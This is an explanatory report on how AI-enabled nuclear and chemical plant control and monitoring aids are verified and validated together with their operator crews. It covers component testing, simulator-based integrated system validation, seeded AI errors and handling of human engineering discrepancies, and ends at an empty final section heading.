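# Validating AI-enabled plant control and monitoring systems together with their human operators

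## Control rooms, AI aids and what validation means

Validating an AI-enabled control or monitoring system means showing, before it goes into service, that the plant, its operators and the AI work safely together. Nuclear power stations, chemical works and conventional power plants all face this task. Nuclear regulators and designers have the most developed methods for testing this, so most of the vocabulary comes from them.

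### The crew and its work

A crew of licensed operators runs a nuclear reactor around the clock from a control room. In the United States, a shift typically has two or more reactor operators at the panels, a supervisor who directs them and reads out the procedures, a shift manager with authority over the whole plant, and a technical adviser who checks the crew's reasoning without operating the controls. A chemical plant or gas-fired station usually has fewer people, sometimes one operator at a bank of screens, but the work has the same parts: monitoring, detecting, diagnosing, planning and acting.

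Suppose a tube breaks in a steam generator, the heat exchanger in which hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of clean water to drive the turbine. Operators are already monitoring pressures, levels, flows and temperatures. One operator detects that the reactor's cooling system is losing water, and another detects rising radiation on the steam side. Either sign alone could have several causes, but together they suggest a broken tube. The crew still has to diagnose which steam generator it is in. Planning mostly means finding the right written procedure and thinking ahead to what the plant will do next. The operators then act by shutting valves to isolate the damaged steam generator and lowering the pressure in the cooling system so that the leak stops. Afterward, they go back to monitoring to see whether it worked.

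Alarms help operators detect faults, but each one only signals that a reading has crossed a fixed limit. A serious fault can set off scores of alarms within minutes, many of them triggered by the effects of earlier ones. Emergency procedures partly make up for this by telling operators which readings to check and what to do based on the results, so a crew can begin protecting the reactor core before anyone knows what has broken.

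Automation changes how much of this people do by hand. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) expect operators of new reactor designs to take few manual actions in routine running and to spend their time supervising automatic systems through screens. Both are human-factors psychologists at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They warn of long stretches of low engagement broken by sudden spikes in demand, and of manual skills that fade without use. These operators still have all five tasks, but do the difficult ones rarely and at short notice.

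Crews practise for those moments in a full-scope simulator, a replica control room with the same panels, screens and alarms, run by a computer model of the whole plant. When an operator shuts a valve, the model calculates the effect on flows, pressures and temperatures, and the instruments respond as they would in the plant. An instructor can break a pump, jam a valve or falsify a sensor reading, then start again from the same moment with another crew. Operators train in these simulators and take part of their licensing examination in them. Researchers also use much simpler simulators, such as Rancor Microworld, a desktop simulation with a cut-down control interface developed by Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. These are less realistic but make it easier to test many people.

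### What an AI aid can do

"AI in the control room" covers at least six different jobs, and the broken tube is a convenient way to tell them apart.

| Role of the AI | What it might do about the broken tube | Influence on the plant in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Flag a slow loss of water before any reading crosses an alarm limit | Yes, through the operators |
| Alarm filtering | Put the radiation alarm at the top and group or hide the alarms that follow from it | Yes, through the operators |
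| Diagnosis | Name a broken tube as the likeliest cause and say which steam generator has it | Yes, through the operators |
| Procedure support | Open the right procedure at the step that fits the current readings | Yes, through the operators |
| Conversational assistance | Answer questions about readings, procedures or similar past events | Only if the crew consults it during the event |
| Direct control | Move valves, pumps or control rods itself | Yes, directly |

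An aid that only gives advice can still do harm, even though a person makes the final decision, because the advice reaches that person during the event and shapes what they look at and do. Alarm filtering probably deserves more suspicion than it gets, since an operator cannot easily question an alarm that never appeared.

Real products mix these roles. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago has tested a diagnosis aid with a language model attached, which lets operators ask about the system and its sensors. Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports that the aid identified a faulty sensor at a test facility for sodium-cooled reactor parts and explained the fault to the operators. The engineers took this as a demonstration that the tool can be trusted in complex systems, but one sensor is little evidence for so broad a claim. The trial shows that the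 aid can find this kind of fault, but not how often it would be wrong or what a crew would do when it was.

Other tools are harder to place in the table. The company Blue Wave has an application that forecasts thermal limits in boiling water reactors, meaning how close the fuel will come to the most heat it may safely give off. Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* reports Blue Wave's prize from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forecasts presumably affect the plant too, but through plans that people make in advance.

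### Where AI stands in late 2026

In October 2026 the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the 94 US power reactors had been offered AI for their operations that year, and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the report at length. "Operations" here means office work. Plants must document how they comply with regulations and how they respond to every problem, even a crack in the sidewalk. Nuclearn, a start-up with more than 65 US partners, sells software that searches those records so that staff can file paperwork faster or find out how a similar fault was fixed years ago.

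The other widely available product is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026 after a six-month pilot. Early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), one of NIVA's two parts answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and the other searches accounts of earlier events by meaning as well as keyword. Both use a family of models that the company trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents.

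A sister product, Neutron, works within a single station, using that station's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, in Communications of the ACM, describes its installation in 2024 at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, where the owner hoped to cut document searches from hours to seconds. So maintenance staff already have AI help with looking up, for example, a pump's history.

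IEEE Spectrum reported that the Nuclearn and NIVA language models are kept out of control rooms, writing that they "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". That statement covers only two product lines, not all plant software that uses machine learning. Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of the AI vendor Atomic Canyon, also expects people to keep making the operating decisions in both the short and long run, for reasons of regulation and risk, according to a summary of the report by a Chinese technology site, IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026). An interviewee named Zhao, in Nuclear News' *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), was sure that the industry would not let AI "take control" of reactors.

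Some in government want to go further. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* covers a talk at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in which a US Department of Energy scientist set out a far larger future role for AI in nuclear energy. 404 Media summarized this in its headline as AI replacing humans in power plants.

The line between office tools and control-room tools may also be blurry. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant for NIVA and aimed to pilot it before the end of 2026. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are adding AI to nuclear simulators for operator training and analysis. A document-search tool becomes a control-room aid when a shift supervisor uses it to decide what to do about a falling water level, even if its maker never intended that use.

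### The Purdue reactor test

PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, has gone further than any of these products. It dates from 1962, has three control rods and is used mainly for teaching. Its whole output would run about ten microwave ovens, according to Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). The university replaced the analogue controls in 2019. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) notes that PUR-1 became the first reactor the NRC licensed to run on fully digital instrumentation and control. That makes it an obvious place to try connecting a reactor to outside software.

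In July, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced that a team had adjusted PUR-1's power from Idaho, automatically and in real time. Patel's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (2026) presented remote, automatic power adjustment at Purdue as a US first in September. The July set-up linked computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. Software calculated how far an auxiliary control rod should move and sent the instruction to the reactor. The rod evened out small fluctuations in power, and nobody at the site moved a control rod by hand.

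Only the second part of the demonstration used AI. The team first controlled the reactor remotely and automatically with what the laboratory calls a digital control loop. A system of this kind needs no AI, because it can simply compare measured power with the target and correct the difference. The team then added a reinforcement learning model, which is software that learns by trial and error which actions bring the best results.

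The test is also weak evidence about how safely the AI works with a crew. The laboratory's announcement gives no figures for how steadily either version held the power, and describes no fault for operators to handle while the AI was running. Chris Ritter, who directs the laboratory's scientific computing and AI division, based the safety case instead on the reactor's own safety controls, which he said "always have the final say in this experiment". The AI was allowed to make only small adjustments to one auxiliary rod on a tiny reactor and could not override those controls, so it did not have to be very trustworthy.

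Slides from Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, describe how a more ambitious controller might use learned models to make predictions within limits set by human-written rules. The announcement of the July test does not mention this design, so the two may have little software in common. One model identifies the reactor's state, such as startup or steady power. Others reconstruct what the sensors should be reading, which helps to expose false signals. Fixed rules then restrict the list of possible control actions, and a forecasting model predicts where each remaining action would lead. A scoring system rejects any action that would break a safety constraint and picks the best of the rest. Chatzidakis also acknowledges, when discussing cyberattack detection, that a shortage of data from abnormal states can limit performance. Anyone testing such a model will face the same shortage.

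### Verification, validation and the whole-system test

A utility that wanted to put a controller like this, or a simpler diagnosis aid, into a commercial control room would face two kinds of check. Verification means checking that the design meets its specification. For an ordinary alarm, that includes confirming that it exists, goes off at the right pressure and is legible from the operator's seat. Validation means checking that the design works in use. An alarm that passes verification can still fail validation if a crew with thirty other alarms sounding doesn't notice it or respond in time.

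Engineers can verify the AI component, meaning the trained model and its software, by running it on plant data and counting its errors. But the error count doesn't measure joint performance, which is what the operators and the AI achieve together.

Integrated system validation (ISV) is the nuclear industry's performance-based test of whether hardware, software and personnel together meet the requirements for safe operation. Trained crews work through realistic events, usually in a full-scope simulator, while observers record the crews' actions and the plant's response. Morrow and Hughes Green describe the aim as confirming that workload, task performance and critical actions stay within acceptable limits in both normal and abnormal scenarios. Testers set these limits, called acceptance criteria, beforehand. Morrow and Hughes Green also ask for "broad sampling strategies", since testers can't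 put a crew through everything that might go wrong.

The practice grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when operators facing conflicting indications cut back the emergency cooling water and part of the core melted. Investigators put much of the blame on the control room and the operators' training. The NRC then had US plants review their control rooms against human-factors guidelines, rewrite their emergency procedures and make far more use of simulators. Checking panels against guidelines is a form of verification, but a control room that meets every guideline can still prevent its crew from doing their job. For new designs and major refits, regulators came to expect a test of the whole system with people operating it.

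That expectation now applies to plants that rely less on their operators. Part 53, the NRC's new rule for advanced reactors, completed in 2026, requires designs to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles". It also distinguishes plants that need operators to help bring an accident under control from plants that can do so without them. Morrow and Hughes Green explain that this classification affects how much human-factors work an applicant must do. Under the accompanying guidance, NRC staff most closely review designs that are novel or in which people matter most to safety. Morrow and Hughes Green include highly automated plants among their examples of such designs.

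### Four views on what evidence is enough

Specialists disagree about how well this system of testing suits equipment that has learned its behaviour from data. Some think the decisive evidence comes from testing the AI component on its own, because a model with measured and sufficiently low error rates can be treated like any other instrument. Others accept only the established whole-system test, which treats the AI as one more piece of control-room equipment and measures how the crew and plant perform. A third group would keep the whole-system test but adapt it for AI by deliberately including wrong AI outputs in the scenarios, measuring the operators' trust, and retesting when the model changes. A fourth group thinks no affordable test of operators and AI can prove enough, so the plant needs several independent barriers, known as defence in depth, to keep it safe even when both are wrong.

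## The case for testing the AI component on its own

The first argument for testing an AI aid on its own is that component tests can cover many cases. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose control-rod movements that bring a simulated reactor to a target power. They ran 2,000 simulations for each version of the model. When they raised the number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the share of runs ending within 1% of the target rose from 6% to 92%.

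Testing the AI component on its own can cover more cases than any study of crews could. Crews take far longer over each event, remember it afterwards and differ from one another. If a crew does badly with an AI aid, testers may struggle to tell whether the aid, the display or a tired supervisor was to blame. When testing the software alone, they can run the same event again with one sensor reading changed.

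Component tests also catch mistakes that a whole-system test would probably miss. An aid that is wrong once in 200 cases has about a nine-in-ten chance of getting through twenty simulator scenarios without an error. The scenarios would then show only how crews work with the aid when it is right.

Engineers can also test a frozen model, one that stops learning before it enters service, much like other software. Andreas Bye, a researcher at the Halden project in Norway, writes in *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026) that testers can to some extent confirm that a machine-learning algorithm gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. He does not extend this to large language models, because they can produce made-up answers. If a frozen model reads only a few sensors and sets only one valve, testers can cover much of the range of inputs it will receive. But a repeatable answer can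 still be wrong, so the value of these tests depends on how well the test cases match the inputs from the plant.

### How the tests work

Testers first need data that the model has not learned from. In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) built a fast machine-learning substitute for MAAP, an established computer code that simulates severe reactor accidents. They had 11,000 MAAP simulations of one type of accident at one Korean reactor design, each covering 72 hours, and set aside 1,100 whole simulations for testing. If they had instead cut every simulation into short stretches and shuffled them before choosing the test data, the model could have scored well because it had trained on the minutes just before and after each test stretch.

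The test should also use the model as the plant would. When this model predicted the next step from true readings, its errors were tiny. When it built each prediction on its previous ones, its average error grew about fiftyfold over the 72 hours. In 3.2% of the test accidents, the forecast was worse than using each reading's average over the accident.

The next step is to simulate faults. To test a diagnosis aid on the broken steam generator tube, engineers would vary the size of the leak, the reactor's power and the other equipment out of service, then count how often the aid names the right fault. They have to watch for help that the model would not get in a real plant. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a system for handling faults in chemical processes, in which a language model picks the most likely faults from a fixed catalogue. In one version of the test, the system tries out responses on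 an exact copy of the simulated plant's true state, which no real operator has. The catalogue keeps answers within bounds, but if a fault is missing from it, any name the model gives that fault will be wrong.

Jeong and colleagues similarly gave their model advance information about when pumps would stop and when operators would step in. When they withheld later changes of this kind from another version, its typical forecast was far worse than the plain average. The good results therefore depend on knowing in advance what the crew will do.

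Sensor faults need their own tests. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their 2,000 runs cover neither sensor faults nor abnormal operation. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) reports that almost every published evaluation in fusion research also assumes complete and clean data, although violent plasma events degrade sensors' performance just before the moment that matters. The paper tests four kinds of model under six sensor-failure scenarios. *Plasma Confinement State Classification via FPP Relevant Microwave Diagnostics* (2025) takes a simpler approach, adding increasing amounts of noise to the measurements and recording how accuracy falls. For fission reactors, *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) covers radiation sensors that drift, spike or fail at overlapping times.

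However many cases testers try, the plant will eventually produce one unlike any of them. A model therefore needs some way to flag unfamiliar inputs, and a fallback for when it does. Jeong and colleagues measured how far each forecast strayed from the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here z is a set of ten predicted plant readings, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how much they vary and how closely they move together. A pressure and a temperature that are each normal can still give a large distance if they rarely occur together. The team averaged D over each forecast and used half of the 1,100 test accidents to set a cut-off that about 40% would pass. Any forecast above the cut-off went back to MAAP for a full calculation.

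On the other 550 accidents, the rule accepted 202 forecasts and sent 348 to MAAP. Eighteen of the 550 forecasts were failures, meaning they were worse than the plain average, and the rule sent all 18 to MAAP. With no failures among the 202 accepted forecasts, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1.47%, from the formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n clean runs. This limit is slightly too low, because the team chose the 40% level after comparing alternatives on the same accidents.

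The definition of failure matters more. Jeong and colleagues also checked whether each forecast predicted the peak core-exit temperature to within 100 degrees and the time of crossing a critical temperature to within an hour. Across four trained versions of the model, an average of 8.8% of the accepted forecasts broke at least one of these engineering limits. The distance measure was barely better than chance at identifying these forecasts. Jeong and colleagues describe the measure as a diagnostic and say it is not a safety gate.

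Many diagnosis aids display a confidence figure, which testers can check. About 90% of the diagnoses offered at 90% confidence should be right. The wrong ones are dangerous because a high figure gives neither the software nor the crew a reason to stop.

Bye contrasts AI engineers' talk of 94% correct answers with nuclear process control, where acceptable failure rates are nearer one in a million. By the same formula, showing a failure rate that low would take about three million runs without a failure. Fast software might complete that many, but nearly all the runs would have to come from a simulator, and an error in the simulator would affect every one. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) lists the gap between simulator data and real plant data among the main obstacles to using AI diagnosis in the field.

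### The tank-level controller

The learned controller that Bye describes does not need such extreme reliability. It controlled the level in a tank at a chemical plant, which a conventional controller could not do, and Bye reports that it "worked perfectly" once trained. Bye heard of it in a talk at a 2024 NRC conference. NRC's *The Future of Nuclear* lists the speaker as Elbert van de Bijl of the automation company Yokogawa, so the tank is probably the distillation column that Yokogawa's AI controls at a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan.

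Bye applies the three questions that the NRC uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Confinement (strictly limiting what the controller can read and change) limits what can go wrong, so that testing can show how likely it is. Backup safety systems limit the consequences by shutting the process down if the controller fails. The safety claim then rests mostly on the backups, as it did in the Purdue test, and the AI only has to be good enough to be useful.

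Yokogawa gave its controller authority in stages. The AI first learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then checked it against past operating records, including what it did when problems occurred, and against live data, with veteran operators judging its instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that operators entered the AI's suggested valve settings by hand during this stage. The AI moved two valves itself only after these checks, behind the plant's existing interlocks, which automatically block unsafe operations. It ran for 35 days in early 2022, and the plant's owner formally adopted it a year later, after almost a year of field testing (Yokogawa, 2023).

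Even if the controller made no dangerous moves in the 35 days, or 840 hours, the run could not rule out a rate of about one every 280 hours at 95% confidence. That rate would be alarming if the AI were the only protection, but with working interlocks it would mainly affect how often production stops.

During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Plant staff say they can always return to normal control. But before the AI arrived, people adjusted these valves by hand, so the fallback still depends on someone remembering how to do this.

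Confinement can also be weaker than it looks. Bye asks what criteria would establish it, and whether hidden links or shared causes of failure might defeat it. For example, if the controller and the interlock read the same level sensor, one fault could give both a wrong reading. Testing the AI alone would not reveal this weakness, because it comes from how the surrounding system is connected.

### The Korean decision-support prototype

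The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute is building a very different system for the control room of the APR1400, a large Korean reactor. *Functional Requirements of an Intelligent Decision Support System Prototype in Korean NPPs* (Jang and Koo, 2025) describes software that checks sensor signals, diagnoses abnormal conditions, predicts how long the crew has before the reactor shuts down automatically, and recommends actions. The software only advises the crew, and its designers class it as a non-safety system.

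The following year, Jang and Koo (2026), in *Extended Testing Strategies for Enhancing Reliability of an Intelligent Decision Support System*, argued that ordinary software tests are not enough for it. They propose four additions:

- **Data.** Testers check that cleaning the data does not distort the physical signal. A filter that removes sudden jumps, for instance, might remove the first sign of a broken tube. They also compare the labels on training examples with expert judgement.
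- **Software supply chain.** Testers list every software component, much of it open source, and scan the list for known security flaws.
- **Separation of training from operation.** Only approved versions of the model can pass into the control-room system, and nothing travels back. Testers compare digital fingerprints before and after the transfer, try to slip in an unauthorized model, and confirm that nobody can retrain the one in use.
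- **Safe mode.** The software monitors its own confidence. If this falls below a set limit, the software blocks its advice and sounds an alarm, and it resumes only once conditions are stable.

The separation tests are especially valuable to anyone who wants to rely on component evidence, because they can check the claim that the model is frozen. If someone has altered the model since it was tested, even thousands of good results are weak evidence of how it behaves now.

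Safe mode has a larger gap. Jang and Koo propose to trigger it with delays, broken communications and software faults, so a wrong diagnosis that arrives on time with high confidence would not trigger it. Their 2026 paper is more a plan for component testing than evidence that the component works, since it gives no error rates or confidence limits and describes no trials with operators. The 2025 requirements do call for a human-factors evaluation using the APR1400 simulator.

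### When component evidence could be enough

Component tests could be enough if no operator relies on the AI's output, firm limits constrain that output, and an independent system limits the consequences when it is wrong. The tank controller comes close to meeting these conditions. Its operators supervise it, but they do not have to interpret a message from it before protecting the plant.

The Korean aid fails the first condition because operators are meant to rely on it. This failure also weakens the other two conditions. Designers can restrict the aid to a short list of diagnoses, but an operator who believes a wrong one can do anything the control panels allow, including interfering with the safety equipment, as the crew did at Three Mile Island.

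Suppose a tube has broken in steam generator A and the aid names B with 90% confidence. A component test records one error. If the crew compares the radiation readings first, they lose perhaps a minute. If they don't, they may isolate the healthy steam generator and leave the leaking one open. The component's test result is the same in both cases. Cho and Lee likewise argue that a correct diagnosis is useful only if an operator can interpret it, judge its credibility and act in the time available.

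Bye attributes some of the confusion to the word "trust". Engineers often use it to mean a system's reliability, which Bye would rather call trustworthiness. Component tests measure only trustworthiness, and operators can trust a system more or less than its reliability warrants.

The crew's checking might be almost irrelevant if the aid made only one error in a million, but none of the tests described here comes close to demonstrating that accuracy.

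### What operator testing needs from the component tests

Even a crew test depends on good component evidence, and current rules may not guarantee any. In slides on gaps in its regulations, the NRC lists initial testing programmes "that may omit AI" as a possible problem. Before operators enter the simulator, the component's developers should be able to hand over:

- the exact version of the model that will go into service, with its displays and confidence limits fixed;
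- a list of the faults, plant conditions and sensor failures that the tests covered, and the known omissions;
- error rates with upper limits for each type of fault, since a good average can hide one fault that the aid nearly always gets wrong;
- a record of how often the aid was wrong at high confidence;
- the time that the fallback takes to start, and how often it starts during realistic events;
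- recordings of the errors themselves.

Testers can use the recordings as seeded errors, which are wrong or missing AI outputs that they deliberately place in a scenario. For the broken tube, these should include at least the following:

| Error type | What the crew would see |
|---|---|
| Confident wrong diagnosis | The aid names the wrong steam generator with high confidence |
| Missed fault | The aid shows nothing unusual while the leak grows |
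| False alarm | The aid reports a broken tube because a radiation sensor has drifted |
| Late answer | The right diagnosis appears after the crew has chosen another procedure |
| Unstable answer | The diagnosis switches back and forth between a broken tube and a leaking pipe |
| Outdated answer | The display still shows a diagnosis based on old readings |
| Loss of the aid | Safe mode removes the advice halfway through the event |

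Recorded errors are better than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot. A model's real mistakes often look plausible, and the screen may show them with a high confidence figure and a sensible list of supporting readings. Testers should reproduce these details too, because the crew would have to recognize the mistake despite them.

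## The case for testing the whole system by the established method

A wrong diagnosis on a screen harms nobody until a crew acts on it, so some people favour testing the whole system by the established method. They would put the AI in a simulated control room, give the crew a plant problem to handle, and judge the outcome as they would for any other new equipment.

Bye argues that engineers should first identify who will use an AI's output and for what, then use that to decide what the tests have to show. He writes that the same requirements must apply to the total system, "independent of the technology inside". A leak-diagnosis aid that learned from data would therefore face the same test as one that follows hand-written rules, because the crew needs the same help from both.

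The argument is strong where it concerns safety limits. New software does not change how much water a damaged steam generator can take before it overfills. The method has also never depended on seeing inside every part of the system. Nobody can inspect an operator's reasoning line by line, so the industry judges operators largely by what they do in a simulator. In this respect, a neural network that nobody can fully explain is less novel than it first appears.

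Bye is less convincing when he doubts that AI will add failure modes beyond those of ordinary automation. He argues that the operator's role matters more than how engineers build the software, yet in the same paper he expects regulators to constrain language models differently from simpler machine-learning algorithms. These positions are consistent only if the safety target stays the same while the evidence that a system meets it may have to increase.

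NUREG-0711, the manual that NRC staff use to review human-factors work, describes the established method in detail. The current revision dates from 2012 and builds on a methodology that O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) published as *Integrated System Validation*.

An invented example shows how the method would apply to AI. A utility wants to add a leak-diagnosis aid to the control room of a reactor with two steam generators, A and B. The aid reads flows, pressures, water levels and radiation, and displays the most likely source of a leak with a confidence figure. It cannot operate any equipment. The times and limits below are invented too, and a real plant's would come from its own safety analysis.

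### Choosing and scripting the events

Two kinds of verification, both described in an NRC document on Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, come before any crew trial. Design verification compares the finished displays with human-factors guidelines. Task support verification checks that operators have every control, reading and alarm their tasks require. For the leak aid, design verification might show that the confidence figure is too small to read from the supervisor's desk, and task support verification might show that operators cannot call up the water levels behind a diagnosis. The utility should fix any significant problems of this kind before the crew trial, which is a more expensive way to find them.

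Testers then choose the events. The NRC asks for a sample that varies in three respects:

- **Plant conditions.** The sample should include normal operation, accidents, and failures of sensors, displays and automatic controls.
- **Tasks.** Some should follow a written procedure closely, and others should require operators to reason for themselves. Operators should also have to monitor an automatic system that matters to safety.
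- **Difficult circumstances.** These include high workload, a sudden rush after a quiet spell, fatigue, noise and poor lighting. Some situations should deliberately provoke mistakes, to show whether the crew can recover.

Supporters of the method can fairly reply to critics that it already covers cases where an aid goes blank or works from a broken sensor. The NRC also warns against filling the sample with events that testers expect to end well, that are easy to run, or that match textbook cases.

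One of the manual's examples would be a good test of the leak aid. In it, a steam generator tube breaks while the radiation monitors on the steam side are out of order. The main sign of a broken tube is missing, and the remaining small changes in pressure and level could have other causes. The crew can treat the symptoms by following procedures, but they need to understand how the plant works to find the cause. Help would be most useful in this situation, yet the aid is also missing the radiation readings.

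The next step is to write the scenario in enough detail for testers to repeat it with another crew. They specify the plant's starting condition, what triggers each fault, how many people are on shift, when to collect data and when to stop. They also script the answers that a maintenance technician or grid controller would give by telephone. A shortened script for the leak aid might look like this:

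| Minute | What happens | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The crew takes over at full power. Unknown to them, a fault has frozen the steam-side radiation monitors at normal readings | Hold a handover briefing |
| 10 | A tube in steam generator A starts to leak | Notice that the reactor's cooling system is losing water |
| 12 | The aid names a leaking pipe inside the reactor building, with 70% confidence | Check humidity and drain levels in the building, which are normal |
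| 16 | The grid controller phones about the next day's output | Deal with the call or put it off |
| 20 | The leak grows | Shut down the reactor and start the emergency procedure |
| 24 | The level in A keeps rising although the crew has cut its water supply. The aid changes its diagnosis to a broken tube in A | Compare the levels in A and B |
| By 35 | The leak continues | Isolate A |
| By 60 | The leak slows as the pressures even out | Lower the reactor's pressure until the leak stops |

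The real software produces the aid's wrong first answer without a script, because the frozen monitors show no radiation on the steam side. The times in the table come from a pilot run. People who want to adapt the method for AI would also have testers plant wrong answers.

### The testers, the simulator and the crews

The NRC wants testers who have never belonged to the design team, although they may work for the same company. Designers who hope for a good result may give a crew small hints without meaning to, or score a hesitant performance generously. The people who trained the leak aid's model should therefore not score the crews.

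The testers write down their objectives before the trials. They would want to show that the smallest permitted crew can find and isolate the leak in time, that a crew can recover after following a wrong lead, and that moving between the aid and the procedures does not distract anyone. They also check the plant's risk assessment. If it assumes that operators will isolate a broken steam generator within 15 minutes, the trials should show whether crews with the new aid do so.

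The simulator should include even the screens and procedures that the scenario doesn't need, because neighbouring displays affect where people look. Its sound, lighting and delays should match the plant's. The aid should be the exact version that will go into service, and it should receive data as fast and as often as it would in the plant. If it takes 20 seconds to update in the plant, it should take 20 seconds in the simulator. Testers have to check all this before the first crew arrives.

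The participants should be representative of the eventual users in qualifications, experience and crew make-up. This excludes the plant's best crew, anyone who helped with the design or took part in earlier trials, and trainers or engineers standing in for licensed operators. In the example, three crews run the leak scenario, each with a supervisor, two reactor operators, a technical adviser and a shift manager. Other scenarios use the smallest and largest crews that the plant allows.

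Crews train with the new equipment until their performance levels off, but they don't practise the test scenarios. Without enough training, the trials would partly measure how fast people learn. An AI aid makes it harder to judge when crews have trained enough, because operators have to learn when to trust the aid as well as how to operate it.

### What testers measure

The NRC's method uses several types of measures. Plant measures record what happened to pressures, levels and equipment. Primary task measures cover the crew's work of monitoring, diagnosing, planning and acting, including any steps that operators omitted or performed incorrectly. Secondary tasks are the work of handling the interface, such as finding the right screen. An aid could speed up diagnosis but still take up the crew's time if they had to go through four menus to see its evidence.

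Situation awareness is how closely the operators' picture of the plant matches its actual state and likely course. To measure it, testers may pause the simulator and ask operators questions, or listen to what they tell each other in briefings. Workload is the mental and physical demand on each person, which operators often rate themselves. Testers also check physical factors, such as whether an operator can see a display while working at another panel.

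Each measure needs a limit, and testers have to say in advance where the limit comes from and whether the measure is pass/fail or diagnostic. A pass/fail measure is used to decide whether the design is acceptable, while a diagnostic measure helps explain why a crew did well or badly.

| Measure | Limit for the leak aid | Source of the limit | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant response | Steam generator A does not overfill | Safety analysis | Pass/fail |
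| Primary task | The crew isolates A, and only A, within 15 minutes of shutting down the reactor | Safety analysis | Pass/fail |
| Secondary task | An operator can open the readings behind a diagnosis within 10 seconds | Expert judgement | Diagnostic |
| Situation awareness | During a pause at minute 28, the supervisor and both reactor operators can name the source of the leak | Expert judgement | Diagnostic |
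| Workload | Ratings are no higher than for the same event without the aid | Comparison with the present control room | Diagnostic |

The diagnostic measures can show when a crew passed by luck. Its members might isolate the right steam generator in time while holding three different ideas about what has broken, in which case the next crew may fail.

Some limits are much better founded than others. Safety analysts can calculate how long a steam generator takes to overfill, but they can't calculate how well a supervisor should understand a leak 18 minutes after it starts. Boring, Joe and colleagues (2015) write in *Operator Performance Metrics for Control Room Modernization* that no standard, predefined metrics exist for satisfactory operator interaction with new systems, especially early in design. Two competent teams could therefore set different limits for the same aid and reach different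 verdicts.

The example also has no pass/fail measure of whether the aid helps, so crews could ignore it and still pass. The method tests whether performance with the aid is acceptable, which is the regulator's main concern, but a utility deciding whether to buy the aid would also want to know whether it improves performance.

### Running the trials and following up a discrepancy

With so few crews, random assignment could easily give one crew all the hard scenarios. The NRC therefore advises testers to balance scenarios across crews deliberately and to vary the order. Every crew gets the same briefing. Operators may still behave unusually because they know someone is watching, want the new system to succeed, or try to guess what the testers hope to see. A pilot run with different operators helps find faults in the test itself.

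Afterwards, testers compare measures that should agree. If an operator's answers show a poor grasp of the leak but an observer rated that operator's awareness as excellent, someone has to find out why. People who did not do the original analysis check it. The testers also leave a margin, because performance may vary more in the plant than it did in the trials, and they write down the test's limitations. One limitation the NRC mentions is that safety and production don't conflict in the trials, since shutting down a simulated reactor costs the company nothing.

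Say the three crews isolate steam generator A at 9, 11 and 14 minutes after shutdown, all within the 15-minute limit, and A does not overfill. But when the testers pause the third trial at minute 28 and ask about the source of the leak, the supervisor still thinks a pipe is leaking, four minutes after the aid changed its diagnosis. The display had replaced the old diagnosis with the new one in the same place and colour, without a sound. A reactor operator later notices the rising level in A and speaks up. The pause may have helped this crew, since being asked about the source of a leak suggests that the answer is in doubt.

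The testers record a human engineering discrepancy (HED), which is a mismatch between the design and what operators need. They then work through four questions from the manual:

- **Which tasks does it affect?** It affects diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis could lead the crew to isolate too late or to isolate the wrong steam generator.
- **Which plant systems does it affect?** It affects the valves and pumps that the crew uses to control the leak, which matter a great deal to safety.
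- **Does it combine with other discrepancies?** An earlier check found that the supporting readings are hard to open. Together, the two problems leave the supervisor unaware that the answer has changed and unable to see quickly why.
- **Does it point to a wider problem?** Other displays may also overwrite old information silently, so the testers look for more cases.

The third crew met the pass/fail limits with only one minute to spare, and a second discrepancy made the problem worse. The utility would therefore find it hard to justify leaving the display unchanged. The designers decide to keep the old diagnosis visible, show the time of the change and add a tone.

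The NRC generally wants designers to evaluate a fix by the method that revealed the problem. Here that means another simulator trial, with a crew that has not seen the scenario. Designers also check that the new tone doesn't sound like an existing alarm.

### Completed validations

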